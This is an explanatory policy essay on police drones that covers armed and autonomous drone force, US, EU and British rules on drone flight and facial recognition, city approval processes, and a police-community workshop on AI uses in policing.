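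Local policy can change more quietly than state law, as it nearly did in New Orleans before police withdrew their draft weapons rule. In 2022, Stanley wrote that American police generally agreed that drones should never carry weapons in the United States, but 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* describes police and drone companies as increasingly eager to arm them.

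### Would armed drones mean less force or more?

Supporters' best argument is that a drone pilot, unlike an officer facing a man with a knife, has no reason to shoot out of fear for his own life. The pilot can wait, talk through a loudspeaker or use pepper spray, and accept that the man might smash the drone. The Policing Project opposes arming robots for now, but it sets out this argument fairly and accepts that such machines could end some incidents without serious injury.

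The case for autonomous force has to rest on speed, because a remote pilot has most of the calm that some people cite as a machine's advantage. Joh explains that a military robot may need to respond within a fraction of a second, and that one soldier cannot closely supervise dozens of robots. Police rarely face anything like that. In the school plan, a whole team attends to one attacker, and the company expects a response in five seconds.

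Critics reply that making force safer will lead police to use it more. Stanley thinks police will inevitably overuse a weapon that puts its operator at no risk. The ACLU has pointed to Tasers, which police often use when they clearly don't need to, for example on non-violent people who have angered an officer. EFF gives the example of devices that imitate mobile phone masts. The military developed them for foreign battlefields, and American police later used one to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. The tear gas in Haryana is a similar case, because it was used against a protest and not a gunman.

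Suppose police in one state shoot 10 people a year, killing 5, and Taser drones replace 4 of those shootings, saving about 2 lives. If one Taser shock in 400 is fatal, police would have to give about 800 extra shocks a year before the shocks killed as many people as the drones saved. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how armed drones could reduce deaths and still hurt hundreds of people who posed little danger. Even people who agree on the figures could therefore disagree about whether police should buy the drones.

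Distance also affects what the person in control knows. EFF argues that an officer at the scene usually has better information than one looking at a laptop miles away, and may feel more empathy. Becker made a similar point in North Dakota, saying that armed drones take the "humanity" out of policing. A remote pilot sometimes has better information, though. The Chula Vista pilot recognised the cigarette lighter before any officer did. But that pilot had time to watch and no weapon. A pilot with pepper spray might have used it before the man lit his cigarette.

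Responsibility is clearest when a pilot chooses to use force. If software makes that choice, EFF asks whether to blame the programmer or the police department, and warns that the manufacturer could withhold evidence as a trade secret. Supporters can answer that human officers seldom face consequences either. According to Stanley, over 98 per cent of police shootings since 2013 have led to no criminal charges against the officer. He uses this figure to argue against giving police another weapon, but it also shows that having a person decide to shoot doesn't guarantee accountability. A drone's video and logs could make an investigation easier if investigators could get them.

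### Reasonable force when no officer is in danger

American courts ask whether police force was "objectively reasonable". An officer may use deadly force against somebody who threatens serious physical harm to the officer or to others. Judges consider what a reasonable officer at the scene would have thought and allow for split-second decisions made under stress, so an officer can kill somebody by mistake and still have acted lawfully.

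Joh asks what should happen to those allowances when the officer is a machine or is safe in another building. Much of the law's tolerance for mistakes comes from sympathy with a frightened person. Without that fear, she suggests, the law might permit force in fewer situations. The natural limit would be to allow force only when someone other than the operator is in danger. A drone could then ram a gunman in a classroom, but not pepper-spray a man who threw a stone at it.

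Joh reasons that if a robot is only property, it should not defend itself against a person, because the law values life above property. She considers whether it might still use proportionate, non-lethal force with a human's approval, but she doubts that the line between lethal and non-lethal weapons is firm. At least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents where American police used Tasers. A city that allows only "less-lethal" drones should therefore expect that one may eventually kill someone.

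The Supreme Court has since made one of her questions easier. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), it told judges to consider everything that led up to a police shooting, not only the moment of danger. A court could therefore ask why a pilot who was in no danger didn't wait. The school drones raise another problem because their pilots work for a company. The constitutional limits on force bind the government, so a court might first have to decide whether a contractor's pilot counts as part of the government.

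### A pause or a permanent ban?

The Policing Project wants a moratorium on all force by police robots, including less-lethal weapons and physical threats. It argues that police are too poorly supervised and too well protected from liability to take on such weapons, and that researchers know too little about how the weapons affect people. The group suggests that a task force could set standards for safety and accuracy, find out what the public thinks, and propose safeguards and new liability rules before the moratorium ends.

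A good test result would therefore answer only part of the Policing Project's case. If a drone picked out the right person in every one of 1,000 drills, that would help with the missing research, but an injured bystander could still find it just as hard to sue the police. Legislators would also have to change the law. Similarly, Joh would ban robots that decide for themselves to use force until there are rules on control, security and accountability.

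The ACLU and EFF want permanent bans on force by police robots. The ACLU's Stanley would forbid the robots even to push or nudge people. EFF's ban would cover both remote-controlled and autonomous machines, and its 2026 proposal lists "kinetic strikes", which would include ramming. EFF accepts that such force might look reasonable in a rare case like Dallas, but opposes it even then because it expects police to extend an emergency exception to protests and petty crime.

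Testing a drone's accuracy can't settle that objection, since a perfectly accurate drone could still pepper-spray a peaceful protester if a pilot told it to. More relevant evidence would come from places that already allow these weapons. EFF's prediction would look weaker if police in North Dakota had armed their drones and used them for years only in extreme emergencies. But if no department there has armed one, the state's experience is little evidence either way. Stanley's argument is more open to evidence than it sounds, because he says that the harms would far outweigh the benefits "under any proper cost/benefit calculus", and someone could try to estimate both.

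Supporters should also say in advance what would change their minds. For school drones, the best available test is a drill that the pilots can't rehearse, with volunteers playing an attacker, fleeing students, an armed teacher and a boy holding a phone. If pilots regularly rammed the wrong person, or couldn't slow down an attacker who knew the drones were coming, the claim that the drones save lives would be hard to defend. For police drones, the most useful figure would be the total number of times officers used force before and after the drones arrived. A fall in shootings would strengthen the case for the drones, but not if pepper spray and Taser use rose so much that more people got hurt overall.

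## Who should decide that a system is ready?

Deciding that a police drone is ready takes more than one body. An aviation regulator can judge whether the drone is likely to hit a helicopter, and independent testers can measure how often its software mistakes a phone for a gun. Elected representatives should decide whether police should film a neighbourhood at all, because that is a political choice. At present, an American police force can often start flying drones with the regulator's permission but without a city council vote.

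### What the aviation regulator checks

The FAA's proposed rule for routine drone flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), Part 108, follows from its legal duty to prevent collisions and protect people and property on the ground. The FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) lists the factors Congress told the agency to consider when deciding which drones can fly safely. They include a drone's size, weight and speed and how close it flies to airports and crowds, but none concerns what software does with the video.

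Under the proposal, every operator would name a supervisor, submit its manuals, and describe its aircraft, the type and area of its flights and its plans for keeping records. Larger or riskier operations would also need a training programme, a safety management system and an assessment of the risks to people below. No applicant would have to show how often its gun alerts are wrong or which emergency calls justify a flight. A police force whose gun detector often raised false alarms could still get a permit if its drones flew safely.

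The privacy assessment doesn't fill this gap, because it covers the personal details that the FAA would collect from manufacturers and operators, not the people whom drones film. *Comments of the American Civil Liberties Union and Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) proposes that every government and commercial operator publish its own privacy assessment before it gets a permit. The assessment would describe the purpose of the flights, the power of the zoom lens, any live AI analysis, and who can see the data. The two groups also want a free phone app for looking up who is flying a drone overhead and why. Police could object that criminals such as burglars would also use the app.

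There is a good case for having a body other than the FAA judge whether a gun alert is reliable or a flight over a garden is fair. Aviation inspectors know about radio links and collisions, but they have no special ability to answer these questions. The ACLU and EPIC partly accept that the agency's role is limited, since they ask it to require less data collection only "to the extent of its authorities". The danger is that a police chief will present the FAA's approval as evidence that the whole system works.

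Part 108 could still improve the evidence on flight safety. Operators would report their total flight hours, emergencies and equipment failures, so the FAA could calculate the crash rates that police programmes don't publish. Cities would benefit only if the FAA published them.

A separate route to permission involves even less scrutiny of a flight's purpose. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026) explains that the FAA can now waive any of its regulations for certain drone operations without finding that the operations benefit the public. The operator must still make a safety case. The FAA says infrequent first-responder missions, for example, could qualify.

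### A late rule and a dispute over right of way

Congress told the FAA in 2024 to propose a rule on beyond-visual-line-of-sight (BVLOS) drone flights within four months and finish it within 16 months of the proposal. The agency missed the first deadline by almost a year and published its proposal on 7 August 2025, which made the final rule due on 7 December 2026. President Trump had asked for the final rule by February 2026, according to EAA (2025), an association of recreational aviators. The White House office that reviews regulations has had the final text since 10 July, and AVweb reported that the review was still under way as the December deadline approached.

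Much of the opposition concerns who must give way. Under current rules, small drones yield to all other aircraft. According to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), the proposal would generally reverse this for Part 108 drones. A drone would still have to yield when the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position or using an airport or heliport, and whenever the drone is in the controlled airspace around busy airports or over the most densely populated areas.

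Suppose a police drone is flying to a crash at the edge of a town while a crop duster without a transmitter sprays a nearby field. Today, the drone must give way. Under the proposal, the crop duster's pilot would have to give way, although a small drone is very hard to see from a cockpit. The drone would still have to give way over a dense city centre. Many commenters said that rules that change from place to place would confuse pilots.

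More than half of the original comments were about right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* (2026). The FAA took further comments until 11 February 2026 and asked whether portable transmitters could help. Transmitters would be a reasonable compromise if they were cheap and reliable, because a drone can avoid an aircraft much more easily if the aircraft broadcasts its position. But some pilots would have to buy equipment to stay safe from drones, which currently have to avoid them.

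*Transforming Aviation* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains why the transmitters matter. Most waivers for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) rely on receivers that pick up these broadcasts, which gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters don't have to make. The FAA can also let police aircraft stop broadcasting on sensitive missions, so a police drone's receiver could fail to detect the force's own helicopter. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can detect silent aircraft, but people in the industry told the GAO that they were less effective than the broadcasts.

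The FAA eventually wants drones and crewed aircraft to share their positions with each other. The GAO criticised it for having no specific actions to achieve this, such as setting clear roles for government and industry or dates for technical milestones. It recommended that the FAA develop these actions and begin to carry them out, and the Department of Transportation agreed. Congress wants a full plan for the future airspace by May 2027, five months after the deadline for the drone rule. The GAO's criticism is about planning and doesn't show that current drones often come close to other aircraft. But AVweb's *BVLOS is Growing. Are We Ready to Share the Skies?* points out that the proposed drone rule would move responsibility for safety from individual licensed pilots to organisations and automated safeguards, and those safeguards depend partly on technology still in development.

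Part 108 would also give private companies a role in deciding where drones fly, routing them to keep them apart as air traffic controllers do for airliners. The ACLU and EPIC worry that such a company could favour the police over a news organisation that wanted to film the same protest, and cite operational needs as the reason. The FAA proposes to require impartial service, but an outsider would find it hard to prove why one flight had to wait.

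### What European law adds

Unlike FAA rules, the European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates how the software is used. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to respond to a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat, or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass its own law to allow any of these uses. A judge or independent authority must then approve each individual use, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

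Under these rules, the operator of a drone that compared faces in a street with a watchlist could search for an abducted child but not for people who had missed a court date, however accurate the software was. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, note that critics think the exceptions are broad enough to permit many of the practices the Act is supposed to restrict.

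The Act also allows "high-risk" systems but requires them to meet standards for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. This category includes software that ranks emergency calls or selects which get a police response, so automatic drone dispatch would probably count. A detector that looks only for guns doesn't clearly fit any item on the list. A European police force could therefore face stricter rules for software that launches a drone than for software that alerts officers to an armed man.

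For systems that identify people by their faces or bodies from a distance, the Act requires more than general human oversight. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, but national or EU law can exempt police if it treats this requirement as disproportionate. The second check would also help less if both people looked at the same blurred picture, as the reviewers at Kenwood did.

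The Act lets developers test high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them. They need an approved plan, and a test can normally last up to six months, with one extension. The people involved must give informed consent, except in police tests that would be impossible if everyone had to agree. Those tests must have no negative effect on the people involved, and the tester must delete their data afterwards. The rule against negative effects comes close to requiring shadow mode, because an alert that sends officers to somebody could easily have a negative effect.

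Many of these protections have not taken effect. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as policing until 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban on live facial recognition already applies.

### What the High Court decided in Britain

Britain has no law specifically for police facial recognition. The government consulted on one for ten weeks from December 2025 and admitted that the existing rules were "complicated and difficult to understand". Computer Weekly's *Metropolitan Police chief warns against law updates amid substantial tech expansion* reports that, according to the government, an ordinary person would have to read four pieces of legislation, national guidance and a range of documents from individual forces to understand why police may scan faces on their high street.

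In April 2026, the High Court rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy. Shaun Thompson, whom police had detained after a false match, was one of the claimants. Under human rights law, police can interfere with someone's privacy only if rules limit officers' discretion and let people foresee how officers will use their powers. In 2020, the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police because its rules left officers too free to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The High Court found that the Metropolitan Police's revised policy set enough limits.

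Jorgensen and colleagues add that the court accepted that a policy which authorised discrimination could be unlawful, but was not persuaded that this policy authorised it. The judges decided whether the policy was lawful, not whether the software was accurate enough or whether London should have more cameras. The case concerned cameras on the ground, and a policy for drones would need its own limits on where they fly and what they record.

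A month before the ruling, Essex Police stopped using live facial recognition after a study it commissioned from Cambridge researchers found that the technology performed differently for black people. At a setting that prevented the system from wrongly matching black people, it was more likely to recognise black people on the watchlist than people of other races on it. Counting wrongful stops would not have revealed this difference.

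Essex's decision supports the view that police can govern themselves, because the force paid for independent research and acted on a bad result. But nothing required other forces to do the same. Central government departments must publish records of how they use algorithms, whereas police forces don't have to, and only two police records had appeared by 2025. By early November 2026, the British government had announced a plan for guardrails and oversight of police facial recognition, according to Biometric Update. The plan will not bind chief constables until ministers turn it into law.

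### What cities can decide

Under a 2021 California law, AB 481, police need a vote by their local governing body, usually the city council, before they acquire or use "military equipment", which includes drones. The council must hold a public meeting, and it can approve the equipment only if no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe and a written policy for its use protects residents' rights. Police must then report every year on use, complaints and costs, and the council must decide whether to renew its approval.

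California's AB 481 brought San Francisco's armed robots to public attention in 2022. It requires police to explain why they need a machine and lets elected politicians refuse it. But it doesn't require police to report error rates or have the machine independently tested. A council could approve a drone with a gun detector after reading only the vendor's brochure, though it could also commission a review, as Berkeley's accountability board did.

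San Francisco's police commission, a civilian body that oversees the department, debated a new drone policy on 14 October 2026. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* describes a room packed with opponents. The draft would allow drones for "public safety response", investigations, training and community outreach. It would ban random general surveillance and the tracking of activities that the First Amendment protects. It would also require police to delete footage of public places after 30 days unless an open investigation needed it.

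An activist from DeFlock SF, a privacy group, asked the commissioners to require a warrant. Anna Carney, who heads Stop Crime SF, argued that officers should have every responsible tool that could save lives. The commissioners sent the policy on to talks with the police union without adding a warrant rule.

If police needed a warrant for every flight, they would lose most of the benefit of a drone that arrives in two minutes. A city could instead let police send drones to emergencies without a warrant but require one before they use a drone to follow a named person for days or search behind a garden fence. At the hearing, Jesus Gabriel Yanez, a recently retired commissioner, proposed that police tie each flight to a specific incident and never use drones for routine patrol.

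Sonoma County shows what can happen when an agency starts using drones without clear rules. In 2019, the county began using them to look for building and land-use violations. ACLU investigators later found hundreds of warrantless searches over private yards and homes, and no published policy. The ACLU of Northern California sued in 2025, and the county settled in September 2026. It agreed to get a warrant or consent before using drones for residential code inspections, to limit how long it keeps data, and to tell residents when a drone has filmed their property.

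The Sonoma drones belonged to code inspectors, not to police answering 911 calls, and a settlement doesn't bind other counties, so the constitutional question remains open. The Supreme Court ruled in the 1980s that police didn't need a warrant to look into a backyard from a plane at 1,000 feet or a helicopter at 400 feet. Katie Inman, a drone lawyer who used to work at the FAA, told CalMatters that those aircraft had people on board, whereas drones can fly lower, hover for longer and carry heat cameras.

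St. Louis set its limits through a police board appointed mostly by the state's governor. Under the draft sent to the board, police could not arm the drones, use them for routine surveillance or add facial recognition without a new policy, according to KBIA's *St. Louis police first responder drones expected to fly by Friday*. They could use the drones to watch a demonstration if this was "tied to a legitimate public-safety purpose". Police had spent six months studying other cities' rules and consulting neighbourhood groups. But the mayor, Cara Spencer, received the draft when reporters did, two days before the board was due to vote.

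Jay Stanley of the ACLU welcomed the ban on routine surveillance but told KBIA that important questions remained about how long police would keep recordings and what they could do with them. He was particularly worried that they might later search the video with facial recognition or other AI software.

The approvals differ widely in what they establish.

| Who decides | What they must consider | What they can leave out |
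|---|---|---|
| US aviation regulator | Collisions and danger to people below | Whether alerts are right and flights are justified |
| Judge or independent authority under the EU AI Act | Whether a live face search is necessary and for a permitted purpose | Whether the same drone should carry a gun detector |
| High Court in England | Whether a police policy limits officers' discretion enough | Whether the system is worth using |
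| Californian city council | Need, alternatives, cost and residents' rights | Measured error rates |

### Should police wait for new laws?

Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, argued in a speech on 24 June 2026 that police who had to wait for a new law each time technology changed "will fail", because criminals adopt new tools quickly while Parliament takes years to pass a law. "We cannot legislate for every incremental development in technology," he said. He pointed out that at least five regulators and commissioners already oversee his force, which is also subject to laws on human rights, data protection and investigatory powers.

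Rowley can also point to benefits that a delay would postpone. Software helped his officers search more than 16,000 hours of security video in 23 major investigations and saved 454 officer days, by the force's own count. He said London's drones reach an incident in about two minutes, compared with about nine for officers. Fingerprinting and body-worn cameras also met resistance at first but later became normal police tools.

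That history is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes only technologies that lasted. Police were similarly enthusiastic in adopting software that predicts where crime will happen, but evaluations cited by Jorgensen and colleagues found no evidence that it reduced crime. Early resistance therefore doesn't show that critics are wrong about drones.

Rowley is right that lawmaking is slow. Europe adopted its AI Act in 2024 and won't enforce many of the duties on police systems until late 2027, and the American drone rule has taken more than two years. But a law doesn't have to name every new machine. Parliament could set rules for identifying people in a crowd, following somebody for days or filming private gardens, and those rules would apply whether the police used a drone, a lamppost camera or something not yet invented. A police force could then buy better cameras without new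 permission, which it would need only if it wanted a new power over people.

Civil-liberties groups want rules in place before police expand their use of facial recognition and drones. Liberty, a British human rights group, has called on the government to halt the rapid spread of facial recognition and introduce safeguards. The ACLU and EPIC argue that American law on watching public places from the air is "murky at best", and that neither Congress nor the states have passed privacy laws to fill the gap. Without clear law, they say, better and cheaper drones will make it easy to watch far more people before anybody has decided whether that is acceptable.

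Police can answer that policies and courts already balance privacy against safety. San Francisco's draft bans random surveillance, the High Court reviewed and upheld London's policy, and Sonoma County changed its practices after a lawsuit. Judges can also consider the facts of a particular case, which legislators cannot foresee. On this view, a general law written now would either be too vague to help or ban uses that turn out to save lives.

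The Sonoma case also shows the weakness of relying on courts. The settlement came seven years after the first flights, and most people filmed by a drone have no way of knowing they have a case. In Britain, the Home Office still illegally holds millions of custody photographs, despite criticism from successive biometrics commissioners. Rowley told Computer Weekly that his force keeps them out of its facial recognition watchlists and that using them this way would be "disgraceful". His assurance may well be true, but neither the law nor the commissioners have stopped the unlawful retention. A new law could fail in the same way unless it gives a regulator the power to inspect the drones' records and suspend flights.

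Police could still fly some drones before such a law passed. The FAA has allowed BVLOS flights by individual permission for years while it worked on Part 108. A city could permit emergency flights for 12 months and ban facial recognition, plate reading and protest monitoring until elected representatives had voted on them. A dispute about those uses then wouldn't delay the ones with the best evidence, such as checking a reported gunman.

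### Harms that better accuracy cannot fix

Much of the case for legislating first would hold even if a system tested perfectly. Suppose Chula Vista's drones make 4,600 flights a year and each films 200 people. That would be 920,000 sightings a year, more than three for every resident. A gun detector that never made a mistake would eliminate false alerts, but police would still have just as much video of people walking to a clinic or sitting in their gardens.

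Accuracy can even make this harm worse. The less often software mistakes one person in a crowd for another, the better it can reconstruct where somebody went last month. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that a Baltimore surveillance programme probably violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Planes had photographed most of the city during the day. People were only dots in the pictures, but police could connect the images and follow the dots over several days.

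That ruling binds courts in only five states, and a drone that flies to one call and returns collects much less than the Baltimore planes did. The ruling becomes more relevant as flights increase and police keep the recordings. A council could reduce the risk by limiting how long police keep video, whether or not the drones' software improves.

Protesters may also stay away because they think a drone is identifying them, even if it isn't. The ACLU and EPIC point out that people on the ground can't tell who owns a drone, what sensors it carries or where its data will go. They cite the widespread alarm over supposed drone sightings in New Jersey in 2024 as a sign that suspicion grows when people lack information. They don't estimate how many people drones deter from protesting, which would be hard to measure because people who stay home leave no record. A lower false-alert rate would do little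 to reassure someone who fears being correctly identified.

St. Louis's rule on demonstrations does little to ease that fear. Police could reasonably use a drone to check whether a march is approaching a dangerous road, but they could also cite "public safety" to justify filming the whole crowd for hours. A stricter policy could require a specific threat, a supervisor's name and quick deletion of the recording.

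Drones can also gain new uses after the public has accepted them for emergencies. Stockton, California, approved a $3.15 million expansion of its contract with Flock Safety that will connect six drones to its network of 120 licence-plate cameras. A resident who supported drones for finding missing children might not want them to help track cars. Even if the software read every plate correctly, the city would still have to decide whether it wanted a record of people's journeys.

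Supporters can reply that a new use isn't necessarily bad, since the same link between cameras and drones could help find a kidnapper's car in minutes. The objection is mainly to police adding a use without a new decision. St. Louis police would need a new policy before adding facial recognition, and a city could apply the same rule to plate reading, automatic following and searches of old video.

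### What police and community members agreed on

Jorgensen and colleagues studied whether police and people from affected communities could set limits together. They brought 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and 4 academics to a one-day workshop in Britain on 13 police uses of AI, with racial bias as the main concern. Participants worked in six mixed groups, changing groups at midday. A group could mark each use it discussed green (use with minimal checks), amber (use only in a specific setting with rigorous checks) or red (do not use).

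None of the 13 uses involved a drone, but some resemble a drone's functions. All three groups that rated live facial recognition marked it amber. Participants wanted police to use it only for serious crimes, not for matters such as cannabis use, and to be open about who is on the watchlist and where the cameras are. They also wanted checks for bias in the software and in the choice of locations and watchlists.

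Participants were more divided about software that transcribes or translates calls and interviews. One group marked it green, three amber and one red. Some feared that it would misunderstand people from minority communities, and considered it too risky for emergency calls. Automatic drone dispatch could depend on the same kind of software.

Participants agreed on rejecting only one of the three uses that the paper's summary says they rejected outright, though they were clearly sceptical of all three. All four groups that rated software for predicting who will reoffend marked it red. For software that advises whether to continue an investigation, three groups chose red and two chose amber. For software that predicts who will become a victim, two chose red and three chose amber.

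Participants generally accepted software that gave officers extra information but objected when it seemed likely to replace officers' judgement. They asked whether a tool worked, whether it would bring a real benefit and whether everyone would share in it. They also asked whether it would still save time once a person had checked the output, the same difficulty Relins and Birks raised about AI summaries.

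The workshop doesn't show what the British public thinks. The organisers recruited mostly through a police programme on racial inequality, so people who refuse to work with the police were missing. Some community representatives needed encouragement to speak because they lacked technical knowledge, while police who knew just as little didn't need it. The paper discloses that one of the researchers also worked as a contractor for the Metropolitan Police. Jorgensen and colleagues say that citing their work as community support for a technology would misuse it, and they warn against applying the ratings in countries where police routinely carry guns.

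The method would transfer to other settings better than the ratings would. Before signing a drone contract, a city could hold similar sessions on each of the drone's functions, show participants the measured error rates, and invite residents who want no drones. Councillors would then know which uses people might accept and on what conditions, but they would still have to vote on the policy in public.
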